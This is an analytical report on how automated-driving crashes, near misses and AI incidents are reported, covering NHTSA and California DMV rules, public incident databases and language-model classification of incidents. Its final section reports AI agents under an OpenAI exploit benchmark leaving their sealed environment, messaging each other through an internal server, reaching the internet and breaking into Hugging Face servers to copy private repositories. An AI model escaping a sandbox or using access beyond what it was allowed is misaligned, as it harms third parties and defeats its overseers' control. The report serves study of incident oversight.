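This can work within months, as it did with the robotaxi developer Avride. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation after identifying 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The vehicles had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped ones, and hit objects partly blocking the lane, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles to replace software that could change lanes without yielding. Only one of the 16 crashes caused an injury, a minor one, so a reporting system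 limited to serious harm would have missed the pattern. The Order requires Avride to report crashes of this kind, although NHTSA also finds cases through complaints and the news.

Some of the most important recent failures involved no crash. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo's robotaxis drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 and reported no collisions. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it. The query covers 2,895 vehicles.

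That same month, Waymo announced another recall because its vehicles could enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* describes three cases in which Waymo vehicles drove into construction zones near Burlingame, California. Again, Waymo knew of no collisions.

Both faults could kill someone, but the Order did not require Waymo to report any of these events. NHTSA can act on information from other sources, as it did here, but bystanders easily notice a robotaxi passing a school bus. The Order gives the agency no regular way to learn of faults that bystanders would miss. California's reports on test driving cover some events without a crash, but they have their own problems.

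### Cruise, Tesla and Ford

On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but omitted the dragging, which employees already knew about. The dragging revealed a fault in the software, but the reports made the event look like a crash that a human driver had caused and the robotaxi could hardly have avoided. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, about 1% of the maximum that the Order then allowed for a related series of violations. In November it admitted filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under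 a deferred prosecution agreement.

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into late crash reports from Tesla. It had found numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months earlier or more. The Order had required Tesla to report most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it told the agency it had fixed. Such delays make the reports much less useful as early warnings, because the software may have changed several times before anyone reads them. They also make recent months look safer than they were.

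A company can also learn of crashes late without breaking the rule, because the Order does not require it to look for them. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites the National Transportation Safety Board's findings on two fatal crashes of cars using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system but had not set them up to send crash data. It learned of a death in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of a fatal crash in Philadelphia a month later when the investigators called.

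### The 2026 renewal

Under American law, nobody has to answer a federal agency's request for information unless the White House's budget office has approved it. The previous approval for the crash reports dated from March 2023 and lasted three years. In March 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on renewing it, and in May it sent the budget office the renewal request with a reply to the 14 comments.

Consumer Reports supported the renewal but argued that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. It also wanted manufacturers that are technically able to receive data from their vehicles to be required to identify and report crashes.

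NHTSA declined to change the Order in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It pointed out that it already limits confidentiality claims to three fields and cannot lawfully publish protected information. It responded to the objection about notice by saying that its definition covers information from any source, including the news. That is true, but it does not answer the objection, which concerns crashes the company never hears about.

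NHTSA generally argues that the Order is an early-warning system, so the reports need only contain enough for the agency to decide which crashes to investigate. It can ask for mileage or other details during an investigation. It rejected proposals to require near-miss reports and fleet mileage because of the extra work for companies, and it rejected independent verification partly because it would delay the reports.

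According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the agency made the 2025 changes partly because the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while its own follow-up often began several days later. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly after a notable crash. Duplicate reports added little and sometimes caused confusion. NHTSA estimates that the changes, together with companies' growing experience, have cut the annual work from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

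The longer deadline seems to do little harm, since a few days rarely matter to an investigation that takes months. NHTSA's refusal to collect mileage is harder to defend as a way to limit the reporting burden, which currently averages about 175 hours a year per company. A robotaxi operator already knows how far its fleet has driven, but a carmaker with millions of privately owned Level 2 cars, some with no data link, would find it much harder to count the miles driven with the system engaged. NHTSA could require mileage from ADS fleets alone, since it already holds them to stricter reporting rules.

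The agency plans to turn the Order into a permanent regulation. Its proposal would give the public another chance to comment on what companies must report.

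## Disengagement and hard-braking reports as near-miss data

For more than a decade, California collected reports of automated driving that went wrong without a crash, which the federal Order leaves out. From 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing automated vehicles on public roads to report every disengagement, a switch from automated to human driving because the system failed or the safety driver took over. In April 2026 the DMV dropped this requirement because it no longer thought the reports were very informative about safety. Companies now report system failures, stranded vehicles, hard braking and police notices instead.

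### The old rule

Suppose the car that cannot recognise a pedestrian under an umbrella is a test car with a safety driver. The driver sees the pedestrian on the crossing, realises the car is not slowing down, and brakes in time. The company does not have to report this to NHTSA, but in California it had to report it as a disengagement.

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the automated mode because the system detected a failure or because the test driver had to take control immediately to operate the car safely. For a car without a driver, the definition covered any deactivation needed for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public.

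Each company filed one report a year, by January 1, for the 12 months to the end of November. For every disengagement, the report gave the type of road, whether the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it, and the cause, in language a non-technical person could understand. It also gave each car's monthly mileage, the measure of exposure that the federal crash reports lack. But the rule did not require the software version, and a disengagement in early December could take 13 months to reach the DMV.

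The last published reports run from December 2024 to November 2025 and cover more than 9 million test miles, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that 4.192 million of these miles, nearly half, were driverless. A year earlier, 552,895 of 4,498,066 test miles were driverless, according to the Escalon Times' *Test miles logged by autonomous vehicle permit holders*.

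Companies did not have to report simulations, driving on private roads or testing in other states. The largest exemption was for driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to run a commercial service. Once a company's cars were good enough for paying customers, most of their driving no longer appeared in the reports. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers.

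### Why miles per disengagement misleads

The California DMV warns that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". That includes the obvious comparison, ranking companies by miles driven per disengagement. The 2023 figures, compiled by the trade publication The Robot Report, help explain why. That year's reports were the first to separate disengagements by who initiated them.

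| Company | Initiated by the safety driver | Initiated by the system | Safety driver's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 191 | 21 | 90% |
| Apple | 2,391 | 803 | 75% |
| Zoox | 4 | 0 | 100% |

Waymo's test vehicles covered 4,858,890 miles that year. That is one disengagement every 22,900 miles, or one every 231,000 miles counting only those the system initiated. Neither figure measures the software well, because the first depends heavily on how cautious the safety drivers were and the second leaves out every fault the system did not notice, including the umbrella fault.

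Zoox reported four disengagements from a fleet of 281 vehicles. The low count may reflect excellent software, easy routes or a narrow reading of the rule, but the reports don't show which. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that companies recorded the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles they drove. Nobody can therefore calculate a separate rate for city streets, and a company that tests on quiet suburban roads looks better than one that tests downtown.

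The definition also left room for judgement, because a takeover counted only if safety "required" it. A company could replay the event in a simulator, find that the car would have stopped in time, and decide that the takeover had been unnecessary. The 2026 rules require companies to report system failures whatever a simulation predicts, which suggests the DMV saw this as a loophole.

The easiest way to improve the score was to intervene less. Suppose that safety drivers take control 100 times in 100,000 miles and that ten of these takeovers prevent a collision. If the company tells its drivers to wait until they are sure that they need to intervene, the count might fall to 50. The company would look twice as good, even if one of the ten necessary takeovers came too late. The rule created this incentive, but proving that a company acted on it would require its instructions to drivers or its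 internal logs.

The evidence that the reports were incomplete is firmer. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) matched crash records to the disengagement reports for 2015 to 2019 and found that some disengagements mentioned in a crash report were missing from the company's annual report. Companies that omitted events they had already described to the same agency may well have omitted others that nobody could check.

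### What researchers learned from the reports

Several research teams used the reports to study how often automated driving failed and why. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) treated disengagements as repeated breakdowns of a machine and analysed those from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo and Cruise, which had each driven more than a million miles, had about one disengagement per 10,000 miles. That is far more often than human drivers crash. Disengagements attracted statisticians because they were frequent enough for a company to observe a trend in months.

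*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2024 machine-learning analysis of the reports, summarises earlier work which found that automatic disengagements became less common as companies gained experience, while the rate of manual ones stayed high. It attributes the manual ones to a lack of trust in the technology. Another possible explanation is that safety drivers were catching faults the system could not detect.

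Causes were harder to study because each company described them in its own words. Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, adapted a pretrained language model to extract causes and effects from the reports for 2014 to 2020 and combined them in one database, so that causes could be counted by category across companies. Earlier work summarised in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* traced most failures to perception, localisation (working out where the car is), mapping, planning and control.

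An engineer can learn from those categories which part of the software failed, but seldom why. An investigation can find more, as it did after a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California in October 2021. According to the California State Assembly, a diagnostic check had wrongly flagged a harmless rounding difference as an error in the car's location. The check shut down the automated system, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Another developer could search its own code for that mistake, but wouldn't know where to look if it had only a phrase like "localisation error", which a disengagement report might contain.

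### The rules of April 28, 2026

The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the new definitions for test vehicles, and the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the schedule for testing and deployment.

| Report | What triggers it | Who files it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A human takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably "on a sustained basis" | Tests with a safety driver: monthly. Deployed Level 3 vehicles: quarterly |
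| Immobilisation | A driverless vehicle stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so someone must retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless tests: monthly. Deployed Level 4 and 5 vehicles: quarterly |
| Hard braking | The system slows the vehicle by at least 3 metres per second, braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or higher | All tests: monthly. Deployed vehicles: no report |
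| Police notice | An officer sees an automated vehicle apparently break a traffic law | Testing and deployment: within 72 hours of receipt, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent |
| Mileage | Driving in automated mode | Tests: monthly. Deployed vehicles: quarterly |

The braking threshold corresponds to losing about 7 mph at roughly half the acceleration of gravity, which a passenger would notice. Police could begin issuing notices on July 1, 2026. Monthly reporting began on August 26, and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30. The DMV does not appear to have published any figures from them yet.

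The new reports are more precise than the old ones. A system-failure report gives the time, the coordinates to four decimal places and a cause from a fixed list. The DMV can also demand camera footage and sensor data from the 30 seconds before the failure. An immobilisation report includes how long the vehicle was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or was on railway tracks. Neither report has to include the software version, although the DMV can ask for it when investigating an incident.

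The umbrella near miss might not appear in any of them, although the takeover plainly counted under the old rule. The safety driver braked, so the system produced no braking event, and the car was never stranded. Whether there was a system failure is debatable. The definition includes "degraded" driving by the system, and failing to see a pedestrian arguably qualifies. But a company could reply that its software was running normally and that missing one person isn't a sustained malfunction.

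### The argument over what to count

The companies collectively opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting. They argued that safety drivers often take over for routine reasons and that other measures relate more closely to safety. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* accepts this argument and describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". But the rule's text covered only failures and takeovers that safety required. If the department and the companies read the same definition so differently, the counts were never comparable.

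A precautionary takeover can be an early sign of real danger. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* attributes 46% of the disengagements that preceded a crash to operator precaution. The sample contained only crashes, so this figure does not show how often precautionary takeovers end in crashes. The new rules exclude precautionary takeovers unless the company also identifies a malfunction.

The companies also persuaded the DMV to narrow the braking report. The department restricted it to faster roads, where unexpected braking is more dangerous, and said a broader rule would capture harmless manoeuvres and mislead the public. It dropped a requirement for permit applicants to explain what caused each braking event and how they had fixed it, because people would have had to write the explanations by hand. Software can fill in the remaining fields automatically. Even so, according to Inside Global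 Tech, the new duties overlap with federal and local ones.

Critics wanted more data on how robotaxis disrupt a city. When a power cut darkened traffic signals in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. The new rules require companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, had asked for regular data on actual response times and objected that the rules rely on companies to certify their own compliance.

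Immobilisation reports fill part of this gap, since the DMV previously learned of stranded cars from social media and the news. But many of the 1,593 stops might not qualify as immobilisations. According to the California State Assembly, the cars eventually completed their trips. A car that resumes driving by itself does not meet the definition, however long it blocked the street.

The police notices have a different weakness. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car, and the DMV depends on the company to forward it. The rules set no penalty for the violation itself.

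### Does hard braking predict crashes?

Sudden braking can cause a crash. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) summarises a study of California's crash reports in which the most typical pattern was an automated vehicle stopping suddenly and being hit by another vehicle. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022. NHTSA investigated Cruise after complaints that its cars braked hard for no good reason and that other cars had run into them. It closed the case in August 2024, after Cruise recalled its software.

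All of this evidence starts from crashes, so it cannot show how often hard braking leads to one. Researchers have answered that question for human drivers by recording everything that happens in a group of cars. *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) recorded 69 crashes and 761 near crashes in about two million miles of everyday driving, so near crashes gave researchers about 11 times as many events to study.

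Simons-Morton and colleagues (2012), in *Do Elevated Gravitational-Force Events While Driving Predict Crashes and Near Crashes?*, followed 42 newly licensed teenagers in Virginia for 18 months. Teenagers who braked, turned or accelerated abruptly more often also had more crashes and near crashes, with a correlation of 0.60. A model based on one month's abrupt manoeuvres predicted fairly well whether a teenager would have a crash or near crash the next month. Given one month with a crash or near crash and one without, it would rate the first as riskier 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But near crashes outnumbered crashes, and a near crash by definition involves a sudden evasive manoeuvre. Part of the correlation therefore follows from the definition, which makes the study weaker evidence about actual collisions.

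It is also unclear whether the result applies to software. A teenager who often brakes hard is probably inattentive or following too closely. An automated car may brake hard because it has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, or because a child has run into the road.

California's braking reports could help separate these cases. They record how the system classified whatever it braked for, with "no recognized object" as one option, along with the distance to the object and the closing speed. An object 20 metres away with a closing speed of 10 metres per second is two seconds from impact. Extrapolating from near misses to crashes requires a continuous measure like this. Because companies also report crashes and mileage, researchers with access to the files could test whether vehicles that brake hard more often per mile also crash more often. They could do this only for test vehicles, however,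 which would exclude millions of miles driven by deployed vehicles.

### When a near-miss measure becomes a score

The new reports also count towards permits. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company applying for its first deployment permit to submit its braking events from the previous 12 months, along with its system failures or immobilisations. This gives the company a reason to keep these numbers low.

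Hard braking is harder to reinterpret than a disengagement because the threshold is a physical measurement. But a company could tune its software to brake at 4.9 metres per second squared, just below the threshold. This improves safety if the car does it by noticing hazards earlier, but if the car brakes more gently for a pedestrian who steps out late, the company's record improves while the pedestrian is in greater danger. Counting hard braking could then reward the software for waiting, as counting disengagements did for safety drivers.

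Near misses can also lead to penalties. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The order followed incidents in which robotaxis drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo knew of no collisions in the cases behind its own recall. Acting before somebody died is a sensible use of near-miss information, but it also shows companies that they can lose access to a market over an event without a crash. That gives them more reason to decide that a doubtful case falls outside the definition.

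Mileage data cannot correct for such omissions. A regulator could instead compare companies on the rate per mile of events that are hard to redefine or conceal, such as injury crashes, and collect near-miss reports separately, without using their number to rank companies or decide permits. It would still need the power to act when a report revealed an immediate danger, so companies would always have some incentive to leave things out.

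## Public databases of AI incidents built from news reports

On March 1, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi reportedly obstructed an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. The federal Order did not require Waymo to report this unless the robotaxi also contributed to a crash, and California's rules do not apply in Texas. The AI Incident Database still lists the event, as Incident 1543, because news outlets reported it.

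Several organisations build databases of AI incidents from news stories and other public documents. The databases cover every kind of AI, from robotaxis to the voice cloning used in scams, and they do not depend on companies being willing to report. But they miss incidents that never become public.

### From news story to incident number

A user of the AI Incident Database submits a source, such as a news story, with its link, author, publication date and full text. The database calls each source a report. An editor then decides whether the report describes an incident, using five tests from Atherton and McGregor's guide. There must be a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence.

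Under the causal test, editors exclude harm that would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A robotaxi that delays an ambulance is therefore included, but a leak of employee data from a company's AI programme is not if it happened because ordinary access controls failed. Editors also normally leave out benchmark failures, service outages without serious consequences, and errors that nobody relied on. A made-up legal citation counts once a lawyer files it in court, but usually not if someone catches it in a private draft.

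The editor then checks whether the event already has an incident number. If a second newspaper covers the Austin ambulance incident, or a regulator later investigates it, the editor adds the new document to Incident 1543.

Merging reports can lose detail, as an example in *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) shows. In Incident 2, a robot punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. According to one attached headline, 54 workers needed treatment, and according to another, 24 went to hospital. The database's summary gives only the 24, so anyone who adds up injuries from the summaries will count fewer than half of the people treated in this incident.

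Editors can file a separate event as a "variant" of an earlier incident if the system, causes and harms are all similar. For example, if a Waymo robotaxi blocked a second ambulance, they could file that event as a variant of the first. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed this category because a single machine-learning system can produce many incidents.

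The editor then writes a cautious title and a summary of about 500 characters, and adds tags for the developer, the deployer, the people harmed and the systems involved. The title of Incident 1543 includes "reportedly" because the editors record allegations without ruling on them. The tags identify the product or model if the source does, but entries have no separate field for the software version. Editors added Incident 1543 between May and July, at least two months after the event.

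Researchers can then classify the incident using a taxonomy, a fixed set of categories. The database hosts two main taxonomies. One, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the harm, and the other, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, describes the likely technical cause. Classifying by hand is slow. When the database held just over 750 incidents, researchers had classified 214 of them under the CSET taxonomy and 188 under the other.

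### Four collections compared

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository also draws on public reports. The OECD's monitor automates nearly the whole process, and the MIT AI Incident Tracker reclassifies incidents from the AI Incident Database. Dashes in the table mark unconfirmed details.

| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
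| Source | News, court filings, official and company documents | Public reports | News articles | AI Incident Database |
| Inclusion rule | A specific event in which AI helped cause harm or near harm | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | An event in which AI led to harm or plausibly could | Same as its source |
| Size | Incident numbers above 1,780 | – | About 19,660 incidents and hazards | No incidents of its own |
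| Automated classification | Editors decide, with software to help find matches | – | Language models decide | Language models apply five taxonomies |
| Near misses | Count as incidents | – | Count as hazards | Same as its source |

CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) warned that conflicting definitions in the first three collections make comparable research difficult. An event that never reaches the news is likely to be missing from all four, so comparing their lists cannot give a reliable estimate of how many incidents they have missed.

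The OECD's monitor is about 11 times the size of the AI Incident Database, mainly because of how it selects events. According to the OECD's description of its method, a commercial service scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these groups a day involve AI. A small language model discards the groups that look irrelevant, and a larger model labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then classify each article separately, and the majority label is used. Another model writes the summary and looks for earlier entries about the same event.

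The results are uneven. In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had two entries for the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, triggered by investors' fears about AI and encryption. Its listed hazards included a speech by the head of MI6 and Tesla's plan to offer autonomous driving worldwide by 2027. It also labelled a romance scam in Taiwan an incident, although bank staff and police had stopped the victim from losing any money. The OECD's own definition of an incident requires actual harm, so this was a hazard. The AI Incident Database would count it as near harm, and its guide uses a very similar case as an example.

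### What moves the counts

The newest entry on the AI Incident Database's home page on September 21, 2026 was Incident 1697. Incident numbers have since passed 1,780, judging by an entry on the database's *Large language model developers* page. The highest number slightly overstates how many incidents there are, because editors retire a number when they find a duplicate.

The database's quarterly roundups seem to show a sharp rise. The database added 101 incident numbers from August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and 108 from November 2025 to January 2026 (Atherton, 2026). It then added 109 from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July, a 36% increase in one quarter.

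But Atherton (2026), in the *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July, warns against reading these figures as a measure of how often harm occurs. Many of the 148 new entries came from working through older reporting. More than half are for incidents dated before May 2026, including at least 47 from before 2026. A smaller backlog could therefore lower the count even in a quarter when AI caused more harm.

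Fifteen of the new entries, a tenth of the batch, concern Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people. The share is that high because Atherton, the database's lead editor, noticed reports of AI-generated videos around the country's election and searched the local press for earlier cases. Other countries may have just as many cases that nobody has looked for. The AI Incident Database's (2026) previous roundup shows a similar effect, with Croatian deepfake cases from 2023 and 2024 among the new entries.

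The OECD's count depends more on the volume of news than the AI Incident Database's does. It rose from about 17,629 in mid-September to about 19,660 in early December, or roughly 25 entries a day. The OECD's monitor was already listing warnings from politicians and executives as hazards at the start of that period. It collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD says later articles are likely to become separate events. If the Austin ambulance incident leads to a lawsuit next year, the monitor may count it again, while the AI Incident Database would attach the lawsuit to Incident 1543.

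The OECD also switched to language models in November 2024 and has been reclassifying its older entries, so a long-run trend may partly reflect the change of method. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's stories into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. This analysis is more defensible because the shares are evidence about media attention whether or not the harm itself has changed.

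### Why some ambiguity is unavoidable

Better editing could fix many, but not all, of these problems. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the database's roughly 750 incidents and its two main taxonomies to find cases where the editing rules were hard to apply.

Some events have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Outsiders cannot say exactly when the algorithm began to affect decisions, and some of the harm continued for years as children went into foster care. An editor could reasonably record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

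When a widely used system repeats the same failure, such as a chatbot giving millions of users the same bad advice, the incident count depends almost entirely on how an editor groups the cases. Other harms are visible only across a whole population. For example, YouTube allegedly recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result, but it is hard to identify anyone whom a particular video injured.

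Even when conventions settle how to count such cases, an outside editor rarely knows a system's exact configuration. The developer may not know it either, if a customer modified the system or nobody kept the logs. Deciding whether AI caused the harm also means judging what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Paeth and colleagues conclude that even mandatory reporting would leave gaps, and they recommend recording the uncertainty. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy does this by marking each technical cause as "known" or "potential".

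The people who run the database and its taxonomies wrote the study, and they know the hard cases well. The study describes the kinds of ambiguity they meet but does not measure how many entries each kind affects.

### Can language models classify incidents?

MIT's tracker uses a language model to assign categories and severity ratings to the incidents in the AI Incident Database. The 2026 World Disasters Report and *Time* magazine have used the tracker's results. When the database published an early version of the classifier in 2025, its *Scalable AI Incident Classification* said that readers should treat the trends as illustrative, because some severity ratings differed widely from human ones.

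In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the tracker's team tested eight models on ten incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified each incident, using only the reports in the database. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a final answer for each incident, and the team scored the models against those answers.

The reviewers often disagreed before that discussion, most of all about severity. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.31 on the severity of ten types of harm and 0.56 on the level of risk under the European Union's AI Act. If two trained people reading the same documents differ this much, a chart of "severe" incidents over time deserves little confidence, whether people or software did the rating.

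Several models did at least as well as this human baseline on severity, cause and broad type of risk. But on the AI Act, four of the eight agreed with the reviewers' final answers less than chance would predict. The team then added five clarifications to the instructions, after which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 matched or beat the baseline on all five taxonomies. It also gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time, compared with 69% for the least consistent model.

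These results are weaker than they look. The team tuned the instructions on the same ten incidents it used for the final test. With only ten incidents, a single changed answer moves some scores by ten percentage points. The comparison also favours the models, because the team scored the models against the reviewers' joint answer but scored the reviewers only against each other. Each reviewer had helped to write the joint answer, so they would probably have matched it more closely than they matched each other. MIT plans a larger study with incidents held back for testing.

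Matching a new report to an existing incident is easier for software. Editors have had a tool for it since at least 2022, according to the AI Incident Database's *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents*. Russo and colleagues tested newer methods on 3,805 reports about 815 incidents. Their best model converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then ranks the incidents by how close they are to the report.

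The model's top three suggestions included the correct incident for 98.2% of 475 test reports. This fell to 77.2% when the model had only the headlines, while a traditional keyword search of the full text reached 58.4%. An editor could check three suggestions in a minute or two, so this would save a lot of searching. But every test report belonged to an incident already in the database, so the experiment did not show whether the model can recognise a new incident, which would add to the database's count. Russo and colleagues have not yet tried the method in the editors' daily work.

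### What developers can learn from the databases

The databases are most useful as an early warning of new kinds of harm. In January 2026, scammers reportedly used an AI-generated image of a Florida couple's missing puppy to demand money for a vet. In April, a family elsewhere in the state reported the same trick with another dog. Together, these local stories reveal a method that other people can watch for.

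Sometimes an incident report is specific enough for engineers to act on. On March 22, 2026, a Serve Robotics delivery robot reportedly crashed into a Chicago bus shelter after failing to detect the glass. Two days later, a robot from a rival company, Coco, hit a bus shelter in the same city. Other makers of delivery robots could respond by testing their own machines on glass walls. However, the AI Incident Database added both crashes more than a month later, so a company that follows the news might have learned of them sooner. The OECD's monitor normally processes events within four days, which makes it better suited to warning companies quickly.

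An engineer who reads a news report about a robot crashing into a glass bus shelter can build a new test around that kind of shelter. But without the robot's sensor data and software version, the engineer cannot replay the crash or find out why the robot failed to detect the glass.

Many entries also involve no technical failure. Of the 148 added from May to July, 64 fall into the groups for scams, political influence operations and sexual imagery. In most of these, the AI probably did what its user wanted. These entries can help a company decide which requests its image generator should refuse, but they contain little about how systems fail by accident.

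The databases can't be used to calculate failure rates, because they don't record how much AI systems are used and news coverage is uneven. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language stories to be overrepresented. They expect harm to marginalised groups, harm inside private organisations and harm that looks like routine administration to be underrepresented. For example, a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance at a mass shooting will make the news, while a benefits system that wrongly rejects a few hundred applications may never be reported. A company can also have many entries just because it has many products or because editors have tagged it more thoroughly.

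### The editors' reply

The editors accept most of these limits. In their guide, they say that a lack of records is no evidence that a country or industry has had no incidents, and they tell researchers not to treat a product as the same system from one year to the next just because its name is unchanged. Their public claims are sometimes bolder. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, calls the database "the world's standard measure of AI harms", which is hard to reconcile with the guide's warnings about counting.

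McGregor, who founded the database, planned for companies and governments to collect and share their own incidents alongside it, but after eight years this has largely not happened. McGregor attributes companies' reluctance mainly to the fear that plaintiffs will use their records in court. Governments have long coordinated reports of security flaws, but collecting evidence of harm could expose powerful companies to lawsuits and is politically much harder.

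McGregor therefore advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' legal liability. The advice for governments is to start with AI security incidents, label them clearly as such, and broaden the collection once they have the staff and procedures to handle it.

This is realistic, but it would leave much of the sharing problem unsolved. If Serve Robotics turned its crash into an internal rule about glass, the rule would improve its own robots but teach Coco nothing. A government collection limited to security would leave out both crashes, because nobody attacked either robot.

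Some companies are finding uses for the public records as they are. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes a system from Trustible, which sells AI governance software and sponsors the database. Each Trustible customer keeps a list of the ways it uses AI. A language model summarizes the purpose of each use in a short statement. It also writes a similar statement for each past incident, worded as someone might have described the AI system's purpose before it went into use. The software then looks for incidents whose statements are close in meaning to the customer's.

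Matching by purpose can find incidents that a search by product name would miss. For example, a company about to give its programmers an AI coding assistant might see an incident in which a different assistant produced unlicensed code. The case study gives no figures for how often the matches are relevant, and the language model may misidentify a system's purpose. A company that finds no match learns very little, because the news may never have covered the failure it should worry about.

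## Investigations of AI laboratories' incidents in 2026

A company can often investigate its own system's failure in far more detail than outsiders can from news reports. In 2026 several AI laboratories reviewed their own logs to investigate incidents involving agents, and published some of what they found. The findings resemble medical case reports, in which a doctor describes one patient in detail. They can show how a failure happened but not how common that kind of failure is.

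### How OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sealed environment, but the agents found each other, reached the internet, ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories.

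Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It cut off the intruders on July 13 and announced a breach on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer concerned about its own data.

Two days later, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual activity on the company's internal servers, which agents were also attacking. Staff began stopping the tests within six hours. On July 20 they found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these logins because of its breach, and it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI announced its models' involvement on July 21.

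This account comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report of August 26. According to that report, the activity behind the July 19 alert was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore discovered the attack while investigating a separate incident, nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. If the agents had not interfered with OpenAI's own servers, the company might have learned of the attack only when Hugging Face traced the server name.

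### The earlier warnings

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that around May 26, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using an internal server as a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were again leaving each other messages. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

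A week later, the agents' heavy use of the server caused an outage. Staff found that someone had gained administrator control. They took the server offline and reported the flaw to the software's maker. They restarted the cyber tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet early the next day, less than 48 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

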